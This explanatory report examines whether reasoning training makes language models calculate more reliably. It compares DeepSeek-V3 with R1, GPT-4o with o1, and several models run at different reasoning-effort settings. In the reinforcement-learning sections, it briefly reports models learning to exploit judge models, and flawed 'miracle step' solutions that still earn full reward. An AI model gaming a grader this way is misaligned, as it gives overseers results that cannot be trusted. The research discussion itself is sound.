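# Reasoning models and standard models on numerical tasks: does reasoning training make calculation more reliable?

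## Reasoning training and what counts as reliable calculation

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers adjust billions of numerical parameters until it predicts a vast body of existing writing well. The resulting model can answer questions, translate, write code and do arithmetic. It contains no calculator, so when a user asks for 47 × 86, it generates the answer piece by piece, as it does any other text.

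Since 2024, when OpenAI released its model o1, developers have offered reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. These models do much better than earlier ones on competition mathematics. Whether they also calculate more reliably is a separate question, and it is hard to answer because a better score can have several causes. The extra training may have helped, or the written working, which an ordinary model can also produce if asked. The model may also have become better at the small sums it does in a single step. A model can instead use a calculator or run code, but Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* that it must still set up the sum correctly and wait for the result.

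### How developers make the two kinds of model

Reasoning models and standard models both begin as a *base model*, which has learned to continue text and little else. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes every stage of their development. The institute trained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion *tokens*, the words and fragments of words into which software splits text before a model processes it. For the larger version, with 32 billion parameters, this stage and two shorter ones after it took about 47 days, and all the later stages together took about nine.

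In those nine days the developers turn a base model into an assistant. Olmo 3 Instruct gives short, direct answers, while Olmo 3 Think writes out long working before it answers. Both come from the same base model and went through the same kinds of further training, but with different material. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developers supply example requests with good responses and adjust the parameters to make those responses more probable. In *preference tuning*, they supply pairs of responses, one better than the other. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates responses, and the developers score them by a rule and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable.

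Supervised fine-tuning shows most plainly how training differs between standard and reasoning models. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write each training example as a prompt x and a target y. Training raises the probability of every token in y, given x and the tokens before it. The target is just the response for a standard model, but for a reasoning model it is y = [r; a], a long rationale r followed by the answer a, so the model learns to reproduce the working along with the result.

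A *standard model* is a language model that developers have tuned to follow instructions but have not separately trained to reason at length before answering. A *reasoning model* has had that further training, usually through reinforcement learning or on another model's worked solutions. Training a smaller model on a stronger model's worked solutions is called *distillation*.

Reinforcement learning for mathematics often rewards the final answer and ignores the steps. DeepSeek used this approach in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It encourages a model to check its arithmetic, because a model that corrects its mistake still gets the full reward, but so does a model that makes two mistakes that cancel out. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey, reports that earlier studies got substantially more reliable arithmetic by rewarding each intermediate step than by rewarding only the final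 answer.

Reasoning models and standard models are less distinct than their names suggest. Olmo 3 Instruct was also trained with reinforcement learning, designed to keep its answers short, and the training data for the base model it shares with the reasoning version already included some worked solutions. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) likewise cautions that the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, keep some ability to reason. Reasoning models differ in that their developers trained them to work at length before answering.

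### Written working as memory

A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it generates. In *single-pass arithmetic*, the model writes the answer with no intermediate steps, so it has to fit the whole calculation into the computation for the few tokens that make up the answer.

A *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps that a model writes out on the way to an answer, spreads the work over many more tokens. For 47 × 86, the model might write that 47 × 6 is 282, that 47 × 80 is 3,760, and that the two add up to 4,042. Each figure it writes becomes part of the input for whatever it generates next, so the network does not have to hold the 282 internally. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such a trace as a persistent working memory, but one that grows with the calculation and becomes hard to use reliably when it is very long. Writing out the steps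 makes each piece of arithmetic smaller, but the model still has to get each piece, such as 47 × 6, right in a single pass.

Getting models to write out intermediate steps is an older idea than reasoning models. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, found that models which struggled with long addition in one pass did much better when they wrote intermediate steps into a "scratchpad". In 2022 other researchers got gains from prompts alone, some as brief as a request to think step by step. But a prompt acts only while the model is answering, and Yu and colleagues list the instability of prompting among the reasons developers moved on to training. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how instruction tuning builds into a model's parameters the directions that a user would otherwise have to type. Reasoning training does the same with the request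 for steps. A standard model can still write a chain of thought when a user asks for one.

Commercial reasoning models usually keep their working apart from the reply. They generate this working as *reasoning tokens*, pieces of text produced before the final answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, depending on the problem; customers pay for them but do not see them. The *reasoning effort* setting controls how much working the model may write, on a scale that can run from none or minimal to maximal.

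### Why numbers are awkward

Ni distinguishes between reading a numeral as the quantity it stands for and carrying out the procedure, both of which a model must get right. Reading alone can cause errors, and some strong models have ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Part of the cause is tokenization, which splits text into pieces without regard to place value.

Some models receive numbers as one token per digit, while others receive digits in groups. *IGC* (2025) reports that the tokenizer for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, takes three digits at a time from the left, with any remaining one or two digits at the end. So 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 89012 becomes 890 and 12. When the two numbers are lined up by units for addition, the 890 lies across the boundary between 123 and 456. The token itself also doesn't show that 890 stands for 89,000 here but would stand for 890,000 in 890123.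 Commas force the groups to form from the right, as in 1,234,567. In the tests of *Tokenization counts* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added much better with commas, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

The other difficulty is that models write numbers from left to right, while carries move from right to left. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) illustrates this with the sum 147 + 255. On paper, one starts at the right, carries 1 from the units to the tens and 1 from the tens to the hundreds, and gets 402. A model that writes the answer directly has to begin with the 4, which depends on a carry that starts in the units column, two places away. Looking one column ahead is not enough, because the middle digits sum to 9 and produce a carry only if the units column does. If 255 were 252, the answer would be 399, with every digit different. The small models in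 the study tended to go wrong on sums of this sort. Llama 3, which writes three digits as one token, has to produce all of 402 in a single step.

Writing out its working lets a model calculate the columns from right to left, noting each carry, before it writes the answer from left to right. This makes the calculation longer and gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

### How small errors add up

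Multiplying two d-digit numbers by hand means multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes d² small products, and then adding those products in columns with carries. Multiplying 47 × 86 takes four products (7 × 6, 4 × 6, 7 × 8 and 4 × 8), and multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a hundred.

If each step goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that n steps all come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Take p = 0.5%, which sounds harmless. Over 100 steps the chance is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. Now suppose the model checks its work, and the checking catches and repairs nine errors in ten. The error rate per step drops to 0.05%, and 0.9995¹⁰⁰ is about 95%. Longer numbers widen the gap:

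| Digits in each number | Digit products | All right, 0.5% error per step | All right, nine in ten errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 25 | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 100 | 61% | 95% |
| 15 | 225 | 32% | 89% |
| 20 | 400 | 13% | 82% |

These figures leave out the additions, so they are on the generous side.

Retrying a step cannot make up for a poor check. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a procedure that generates a step, checks it, keeps the first candidate that passes, and gives up after R rejections. If the check rejects a candidate with probability at most ρ, and a candidate that passes is wrong with probability at most α, then all N steps are correct with probability at least [(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ. More retries shrink ρᴿ but do not reduce α. In a hypothetical example with 100 steps, up to twelve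 attempts at each, a check that rejects half of all candidates, and one wrong step among every 5,000 that pass, the bound is just over 95.6%. Guaranteeing 95% over 100 steps requires α below roughly one in 2,000, which is a demanding standard for a model that checks its own work.

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ is a disputed simplification. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors are not spread evenly across tokens. Most tokens become easier to predict as the text grows, and only about 5% to 10% depend on distant context, so the exponent should count only these critical tokens. This seems right for prose but is less convincing for long multiplication. The words between the figures may be easy to predict, but every digit product enters the answer, and, as Ni stresses, one wrong intermediate figure ruins an otherwise flawless argument. The formula also assumes that errors are independent,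 which is doubtful because a model that gets 7 × 8 wrong once will probably get it wrong again. It explains why longer calculations are less reliable but does not predict any particular model's score.

### What each kind of comparison can show

Experiments on reasoning training differ in what they hold fixed, and that decides what anyone can conclude from them.

A comparison *between models* sets a reasoning model beside a standard model with a different history. Ettinger and colleagues list scores on MATH, a collection of competition problems, where Olmo 3.1 Think 32B got 96.2 and Olmo 2 Instruct 32B, from the previous generation, got 49.2. Both have 32 billion parameters, but their base models differ, as does nearly everything that went into them, so the 47-point gap can't be credited to reasoning training alone. A comparison between models can show that one calculates better than another,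 but not why.

A *shared-base* comparison tests models that were trained differently from the same base model. Examples are Olmo 3 Instruct and Olmo 3 Think, and the three descendants of Qwen2.5-7B in *Reasoning as State Transition*, which were trained by instruction tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning. The models share their size, original training text and the way numbers are split into tokens, so a difference in scores has to come from the later training. No other design isolates the effect of that training. The comparison still needs care, because a reasoning model usually writes far more when it answers. If the standard version must answer immediately, the experiment mixes the effect of the training with the effect of writing out the steps. A fair test lets both versions write out their steps. Forbidding both from doing so would test their single-pass arithmetic instead.

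An *effort* comparison keeps one model and turns its reasoning up or down, as Kreitner and colleagues do for part of their evidence. The parameters stay the same, so the result shows the effect of additional working, not of training. The low setting is a poor stand-in for a standard model. The machine-learning writer Raschka explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that models learn their low, medium and high settings in training, so a reasoning model at low effort is still doing what its developers trained it to do. The setting with no working at all is also disappearing. In OpenAI's current line-up, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests for it.

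### What reliable calculation requires

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to argue that an average success rate does not distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. For calculation, it helps to set three separate requirements.

One standard for reliable calculation is that the answer be right in every digit. *Exact-match accuracy* is the share of answers that meet this standard, to however many digits the question requires. If a model gives 4,043 for 47 × 86, the answer counts as wrong even though it is off by only about 0.025%. The standard is this strict because, as Kreitner and colleagues observe, a mistake in the fourth significant digit barely affects an ordinary measure of relative error but may matter a great deal in practice.

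The answer should also stay right when the numbers change. The method for working out 47 × 86 also works for 48 × 97, so a model that does well on published problems but worse on copies with new numbers was relying on something besides the method. Rabanser and colleagues measure a broader property, robustness, by dividing accuracy under altered conditions by accuracy under the original ones, capped at one. They alter conditions by, for example, rephrasing instructions or reordering data fields, but the same ratio works for altered numbers.

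Reliable calculation can also mean getting the right answer on every attempt. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so their answers to the same question can vary. *pass@k* is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced *pass^k*, the share that a model solves in all k attempts, to evaluate customer-service agents. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability R, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − R)ᵏ and pass^k = Rᵏ. If R is 90%, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 66%.

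Real attempts are seldom independent. Two models can each get half of their answers right and still differ over repeated attempts. If model A solves half the problems every time and never solves the rest, its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 50%. If model B solves every problem half the time, its pass@4 is 94% and its pass^4 is 6%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows more generally that when attempts share a hidden cause of success or failure, pass^k is at least Rᵏ, and a large gap is a sign that the attempts were not independent. Liu and colleagues found a similar contrast between models when they gave eight reasoning models 32 attempts at each of a set of additions and multiplications. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could have very different coverage after many.

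Model A is easier to use, since a user can learn which problems to trust it with. But consistency alone is worth little. For example, Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency as (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p, which gives a full score to a task that the model fails every time. Reliability in calculation has to mean being consistently correct. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way for elementary questions, as being correct across repeated runs and across closely related variants, with pass@k as the ceiling of a model's performance and pass^k as the floor.

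Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or makes them more reliable at what they can already do. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports evidence for both views. Some results suggest that training mostly raises pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, and that the base model catches up when given enough attempts. Others show trained models finding solutions that the base model never produces. Even if training only raised pass@1, it would make calculation more reliable. A bookkeeper can't use a base model that gets a sum right once in thirty tries, but could use the same model if training brought it close to thirty out of thirty.

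## DeepSeek-V3 against R1, and GPT-4o against o1

DeepSeek built V3, a standard model released in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, on the same base model. Because they share a base and DeepSeek published how it trained them, comparing them is a good way to look for the effect of reasoning training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 look like a similar pair, but OpenAI has published no comparable account of how it made o1, so a gap between those two could have other causes.

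### How DeepSeek trained R1

V3 and R1 share a base model, V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. The text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the training data already included many worked solutions before any fine-tuning. DeepSeek made V3 in the usual way for a standard model, fine-tuning the base on examples and then applying reinforcement learning.

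R1 began with an experiment called R1-Zero, in which DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base without first training it on examples. The prompt asked the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. In each training step, the model attempted 32 questions, 16 times each. For mathematics questions, a program compared the final answer with the reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The model also received a separate reward for using the tags. The 26,000 mathematics questions came from exams and competitions. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

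The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares the 16 attempts at each question. An attempt with reward r gets the score A = (r − mean) / std, where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive A more probable and attempts with a negative A less probable. When all 16 attempts use the tags properly, their rewards differ only if some answers are right and others wrong. If four are right, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If 15 are right, each right answer scores about +0.26 and the wrong one about −3.9. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every attempt scores zero and the question provides no training signal.

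DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the AIME, a 15-problem American competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's success rate on the 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

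R1-Zero's working was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make a usable product, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and reached R1 through three intermediate models. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the scores at each stage, including those on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH collection:

| Model | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 77.9% | 95.9% |
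| Dev1 | Fine-tuning V3-Base on a few thousand rewritten solutions | 59.0% | 94.2% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on Dev1 | 74.0% | 95.9% |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning V3-Base on about 800,000 samples | 78.1% | 95.4% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on Dev3 | 79.8% | 97.3% |

The solutions behind Dev1 came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept those that were readable and ended in the right answer, and human annotators and V3 rewrote them in a conversational style. V3 also supplied short worked answers to sums as simple as 5 + 4. For Dev3, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct reasoning solutions from the model produced by the first round of reinforcement learning and added some 200,000 examples of other tasks. It later trained smaller, distilled models on the same material. The last round of reinforcement learning added ordinary requests, which other models scored for helpfulness and harmlessness. Most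 of the gain in mathematics had already come with R1-Zero.

### What a reward for the final answer teaches about arithmetic

DeepSeek's reward ignores the steps, so a slip lowers the reward only if it changes the final answer. In a competition problem it usually does, because the answer is an exact number and a wrong figure in the middle carries through to the end. The reward therefore discourages slips, and it penalises an attempt most heavily when the other 15 attempts at the question were right. But the penalty applies to the whole attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens, while the slip may occupy only one or two. Over many questions, training can instead favour habits that distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. Rechecking a result is one such habit, which is probably why it became more common.

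A model can make a calculation error and still reach the right answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies flawed solutions with correct answers from a small model, Qwen3-4B-Outcome. In one, the model calculates x = −5 where the correct value is 5, but the question asks for |x|, so the final answer is correct. In others, an unsound method happens to give the right number, or the right value appears after several confused steps. According to *FAPO* (2025), the share of such solutions stayed at around 30% during reinforcement learning even as accuracy rose, and they earned the same reward as sound ones. That figure includes errors in logic as well as calculation, so it is not a rate of arithmetic errors. DeepSeek also chose its fine-tuning solutions by their final answers, so R1 may well have learned from some with arithmetic errors.

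DeepSeek's later paper *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the final answer as an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning, and reports that models rewarded for correct final answers often accept flawed proofs as valid. This would be a serious weakness in calculation too, but sums are easier to check than proofs because a model can redo the sum and compare the two results.

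The obvious remedy would be to reward each step, and DeepSeek tried it. The company found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and it concluded that a model would learn to exploit any other model used as the judge. These objections are weaker for arithmetic, because a calculator can check whether 47 × 6 is 282 regardless of how the solution is worded.

The training questions matter as much as the reward. Exam and competition problems tend to use numbers that work out neatly, so a model trained on them gets little practice at multiplying two arbitrary five-digit numbers. If R1 does this well, the skill is largely a by-product of training on other kinds of problems.

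### Competition scores as a starting point

DeepSeek published these scores for the two pairs in 2025:

| Test | V3 | R1 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% | 9.3% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | 90.2% | 97.3% | 74.6% | 96.4% |
| AIME 2025, problems solved out of 15 | 3.3 | 11.3 | 2.0 | 12.0 |

In its own runs, DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts at each AIME question and 16 at each MATH-500 question, so its percentages are steadier than those from a single run. It took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. The 2025 AIME gives the safest comparison, because the organisers set it after DeepSeek had trained R1. V3 did much worse on it than on the 2024 problems, while R1 did only slightly worse, so memorisation does not explain R1's lead.

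The gap between V3 and R1 must come from their later training, but the scores don't show how much of it is due to what R1 learned and how much to the extra working it writes. On 366 problems from 2024 competitions, R1 solved 61.8% and generated 8,793 tokens of working on average. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens, enough for a short chain of thought. DeepSeek then had GPT-4o answer each problem 16 times and took the most common answer. This used more tokens than R1 did, but GPT-4o's score barely moved. On AIME 2024, a vote over 64 answers raised its score from 9.3% to 13.4%. Many short attempts evidently can't replace one long one, because none of them builds on the others. The test doesn't show how well a standard model would do if it could sustain one long attempt. DeepSeek later released V3.1, a single model that can answer with or without long working.

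To solve a competition problem, a model has to find an approach and then carry it out, and a failure at either stage scores zero, so these scores don't measure arithmetic on its own. Suppose a model finds a workable approach with probability q and then needs 20 calculations, each of which independently goes wrong with probability p. Its expected score is q(1 − p)²⁰. V3's 39.2% on AIME 2024 would fit a model that finds an approach to 40% of the problems and gets one calculation in a thousand wrong. It would also fit a model that finds an approach to 80% and gets 3.5% of its calculations wrong, an error rate far too high for bookkeeping. R1's higher score could reflect a higher q, a lower p, or both.

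The problems also vary in how much calculation they need. The newsletter lemmata, in *ai did well on the 2025 aime*, observed that several of the harder problems are hard because of the computation, while the very hardest depend on an idea that is difficult to spot. AI models seemed to use long calculations more readily than shorter, more insightful solutions, and they sometimes made careless errors. A model that uses the longer method needs better arithmetic to get the same score. The competitions also no longer separate models as well as they once did. In November 2025, Shao and colleagues wrote that this kind of training had saturated the AIME.

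### A direct test of the four models

Zhang and Graf (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, tested the same four models on problems closer to plain calculation. They generated the questions from templates with variables and constraints, so the exact questions were not in the models' training data, and chose templates on which language models tend to fail.

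In one template, the model must multiply two five-digit numbers. In another, an algebra word problem, it must find two two-digit numbers from their sum and product. If the sum is 61 and the product is 888, the numbers are 24 and 37. In the number-theory template, the model must find positive whole numbers x and y that satisfy an equation such as 2x² = 3y³. One solution is x = 18 and y = 6, which makes both sides 648. Finding it requires recognizing that the powers of 2 and of 3 must match on the two sides.

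Zhang and Graf generated ten questions from each template and put them to each model in three separate runs, which makes 30 answers per model and category:

| Model | Five-digit products | Sum-and-product problems | Number theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (standard) | 2 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (standard) | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
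| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 4 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

o1 beat GPT-4o in every category, and on multiplication the gap was almost as wide as possible. R1 did not beat V3 in any category. The two tied on algebra, and R1 did far worse on multiplication. In number theory R1 got one fewer answer right, which is not a meaningful difference in a sample of this size.

R1's four correct products are probably a poor measure of its arithmetic. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports a larger test, with 40 pairs of numbers at each length and six attempts at each pair. R1 always succeeded on numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed on numbers with more than twelve. In between, accuracy rose as the working got longer, then fell. One suggested reason for the fall is that R1 sometimes finds the right result, wrongly rejects it when checking, and ends with a different one.

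R1 failed almost completely on five-digit products in Zhang and Graf's test and succeeded consistently in the other. Chance can't explain the gap, so something in the set-up must differ. Zhang and Graf attribute the failures to "overthinking", in which the model spends so long reflecting on intermediate steps that it misses something essential. That may be what happened, but they do not state what token limit, if any, they set, whereas the other test allowed up to 32,000 tokens. A limit that cut R1 off before it finished could produce a result like theirs. The prompt could also matter, since DeepSeek warns that R1 is sensitive to it. Until someone repeats the test under matched conditions, the score of four out of 30 is weak evidence that reasoning training damaged R1's multiplication.

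V3's result is more informative. Although it is a standard model, it got 28 of the 30 products right. It missed two in its first run and none in the next two, so its pass@3 was 100% and its pass^3 was 80%, against 100% on both for o1. A reasoning model has little room to improve on that at five digits, and longer numbers would give a better test. GPT-4o, also a standard model, got only 2 products right, so it differed from V3 almost as much as it differed from o1. Reasoning training doesn't explain the gap between V3 and GPT-4o, and whatever does could also account for part of the gap between GPT-4o and o1.

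All four models are now superseded, and ten questions from each of three templates is a small sample. The 30 answers for each template come from three runs of the same ten questions, so they provide less evidence than 30 independent answers would.

### Slips and misunderstandings

To see where solutions went wrong, Zhang and Graf also split each one into steps and gave each step one of four labels. A *conditionally correct* step is right given the steps before it, so a model does not lose credit twice for one mistake. A *procedural error* is a slip in copying, arithmetic or handling symbols. A *conceptual error* is a misunderstanding of the problem or the mathematics. An *impasse* is a step where the solver cannot go on. In working out 47 × 86, adding 282 and 3,760 to get 3,942 would be a procedural error. Adding 282 and 376 because the solver did not see that the 8 in 86 stands for 80 would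 be a conceptual error.

Most steps were correct, and the most common errors were procedural. GPT-4o made the most of these, in multiplication and number theory. In multiplication, the mistake often came at the end, when the model added its partial products, which fits the earlier point that additions with long carries are awkward for a model that writes from left to right. Conceptual errors were rarer and occurred mainly in number theory, for GPT-4o, V3 and R1.

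The labels may be unreliable because o1 assigned them. A human expert reviewed o1's labels for 70 multiplication steps, and agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For labels that GPT-4o produced, kappa was 0.37. But the expert was checking existing labels, which tends to raise agreement. The labels also leave some wrong answers unexplained. Zhang and Graf report no clear errors in V3's multiplication, GPT-4o's algebra or o1's own number theory, although these sets contain two, five and five wrong answers, and a calculation can't end in a wrong number if every step is right. They suggest that subtle numerical inaccuracies are the cause. If so, the labelling missed them, and the true share of procedural slips is probably higher than the labels show.

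Standard models can catch some of these slips without further training. When Zhang and Graf let two agents running on a standard model discuss each problem and check each other's work, V3 went from 21 to 30 correct answers in number theory, and GPT-4o from 8 to 15. On the five-digit products, GPT-4o went from 2 to 14, less than half of o1's score.

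## Reasoning turned up and down on nine numerical tasks

GPT-4o and o1 differ in so many ways that we can't tell from their scores why one multiplies better than the other. A cleaner test uses the same model and changes only how much reasoning it may write. Kreitner and colleagues did this in a study they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They gave eight models from 2025 nine numerical tasks, with 500 problems in each. Five models ran both with and without long reasoning, while the others ran either only with it or only without it.

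### The problems

Three of the tasks require only comparisons: finding the largest or smallest number in a list, choosing the interval that contains a number, and sorting a list. Another three require one operation each, which is addition (or subtraction), multiplication or division. The other three, which require several operations, are exponentiation (including roots), the mean of two to five numbers, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the numbers spread around their mean.

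The numbers range in magnitude from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, many with decimals and some negative. Answers have up to 15 significant digits, not counting leading or trailing zeros. Difficulty varies widely within a task. For multiplication, Kreitner and colleagues drew the total number of significant digits in the two factors uniformly from 2 to 34, so problems range from 0.3 × 7,000 to products of two very long numbers. A model that scores 20% therefore probably gets most short products right and nearly all long ones wrong. A model that solved only the problems with up to six digits in total, such as 123 × 456, would score about 15%, and one that solved only those with up to nine, such as 1,234 × 56,789, would score about 24%.

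The instructions were to give only the answer, without explaining, showing steps, calling any tool or using a calculator. A reasoning model could still generate reasoning tokens before its reply, but a standard model had nowhere to write its working.

### Two ways of scoring an answer

Kreitner and colleagues report exact-match accuracy on the first 15 significant digits, and also a score that gives partial credit. It starts from a measure of relative error called sMAPE. If y is the true answer and ŷ the model's, then

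sMAPE = |ŷ − y| / (|y| + |ŷ|)

log-sMAPE = −log₁₀(sMAPE) / 15, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose a model answers 4,050 for 47 × 86, which is 4,042. The difference is 8 and the two numbers sum to 8,092, so sMAPE is about 10⁻³. Its base-10 logarithm is about −3, and the score is 3/15 = 0.2. Each further tenfold gain in accuracy adds 1/15. Kreitner and colleagues interpret the score as the share of the 15 digits that are right before the first error. This is only approximate, since 0.2 corresponds to three digits but 4,050 and 4,042 share only the first two. sMAPE is also about half the ordinary relative error, because it divides by the sum of the two numbers, so an ordinary relative error of 10⁻³ scores about 0.22.

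The score is useful for comparing poor answers with worse ones, but it is too generous for judging reliability. An answer that is off by one in the fifteenth digit scores at least 0.95. On addition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact-match accuracy rose from 82.2% with little reasoning to 91.0% with a lot, but its average log-sMAPE fell from 99.6% to 97.4% because it made fewer but larger errors in place of many tiny ones.

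How well the models do on addition overall also depends on the score used. Kreitner and colleagues describe models as excellent at it with or without reasoning, which is fair by log-sMAPE. But by exact match, the models that ran with no reasoning got between 50.0% and 74.6% of the sums right, which is too unreliable for accounting.

### Accuracy and its cost in tokens

The table shows exact-match accuracy in percent on four of the tasks and the average number of tokens each model generated per multiplication. GPT OSS 120B is an open model from OpenAI, Qwen3 comes from Alibaba, Kimi K2 from Moonshot AI and Llama 4 Maverick from Meta.

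| Model | Reasoning | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Standard deviation | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 76.6 | 14.2 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | maximal | 98.4 | 97.8 | 91.4 | 34.4 | 8,749 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | none | 74.6 | 20.2 | 16.4 | 3.4 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | maximal | 92.4 | 63.6 | 54.0 | 11.0 | 6,921 |
| Qwen3 235B | none | 64.4 | 18.2 | 15.6 | 3.0 | 22 |
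| Qwen3 235B | maximal | 92.0 | 64.2 | 47.0 | 12.8 | 5,789 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | minimal | 82.2 | 20.6 | 21.8 | 4.4 | 101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | maximal | 91.0 | 42.2 | 48.0 | 8.8 | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 72.2 | 13.6 | 17.4 | 2.8 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | maximal | 84.0 | 27.8 | 31.6 | 7.0 | 13,698 |
| GPT OSS 120B | maximal | 89.4 | 87.2 | 45.4 | 12.6 | 1,820 |
| Kimi K2 | none | 70.2 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 2.6 | 78 |
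| Llama 4 Maverick | none | 50.0 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 2.2 | 11 |

In all five pairs, more reasoning raised accuracy on all four tasks. With 500 problems, chance moves a score by at most about 4.5 points in either direction, so it does not explain the large gaps on multiplication and division. GPT-5's error rate on multiplication fell from about 86% to 2.2%, but it generated more than 400 times as many tokens.

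However, long reasoning did not make every model accurate. GPT OSS 120B was second only to GPT-5 on multiplication and used the fewest tokens per correct product of any model with reasoning on, roughly 2,100. Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 49,000. The "maximal" reasoning setting differed between models, and Kreitner and colleagues capped Gemini's at 24,576 tokens. Gemini averaged 20,149 tokens on exponentiation, so it may sometimes have reached the cap.

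Most models scored above 95% on the comparison tasks without reasoning, so there was little room to improve. With reasoning on, every model scored at least 99% on each of these tasks. Choosing the right interval was somewhat harder without reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 81.4% to 99.8% on that task when reasoning was turned on.

Standard deviation was the hardest of the four tasks in the table. A model has to find the mean, square each number's distance from it, average the squares and take a square root, all to 15 digits. GPT-5 used 19,709 tokens per problem and was right 34.4% of the time, but its log-sMAPE was 74.4%. If exact answers count as 1, its wrong answers averaged about 0.61, or roughly nine correct leading digits, which is more than enough for most practical purposes.

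Some of those wrong answers may be due to the prompt's wording, "the std of the list," which doesn't specify whether to divide by the number of values or by one less, as statisticians usually do with a sample. Kreitner and colleagues divide by the number of values. An answer using the other convention would score below 0.09, so given GPT-5's average score, at most about 28% of its answers could be of this kind. It got 65.6% wrong, so most of its errors must have another cause.

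Exact match also seems too strict a test for the mean. With reasoning on, GPT-5, GPT OSS 120B, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all scored between 71.0% and 73.8% on this task, though their multiplication scores ranged from 63.6% to 97.8%. Their wrong means were correct to about 12 or 13 digits on average. The similar ceiling seems to come more from the task than from the models. If the reference answers were computed in ordinary double-precision arithmetic, which keeps 15 to 17 digits, their last digits could be wrong, especially when positive and negative numbers nearly cancel. Addition and multiplication are safer tasks to draw conclusions from.

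### Whether each pair is really one model

Comparing effort levels works only if both rows of a pair describe the same model parameters. GPT-5 meets this condition because, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers*, the GPT-5 in the API is the reasoning model, and the non-reasoning model in ChatGPT is a different one. DeepSeek-V3.1 is also a single model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kreitner and colleagues changed only the reasoning budget, from 128 tokens to 32,768.

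Qwen3 is the exception because its two rows differ in both training and working. The study used the July 2025 version, and Nebius (2025), a cloud provider, quotes the decision by Qwen, Alibaba's model team, to "train Instruct and Thinking models separately". The first version, released in April, was a single model that switched between thinking and non-thinking modes, according to Qwen's documentation.

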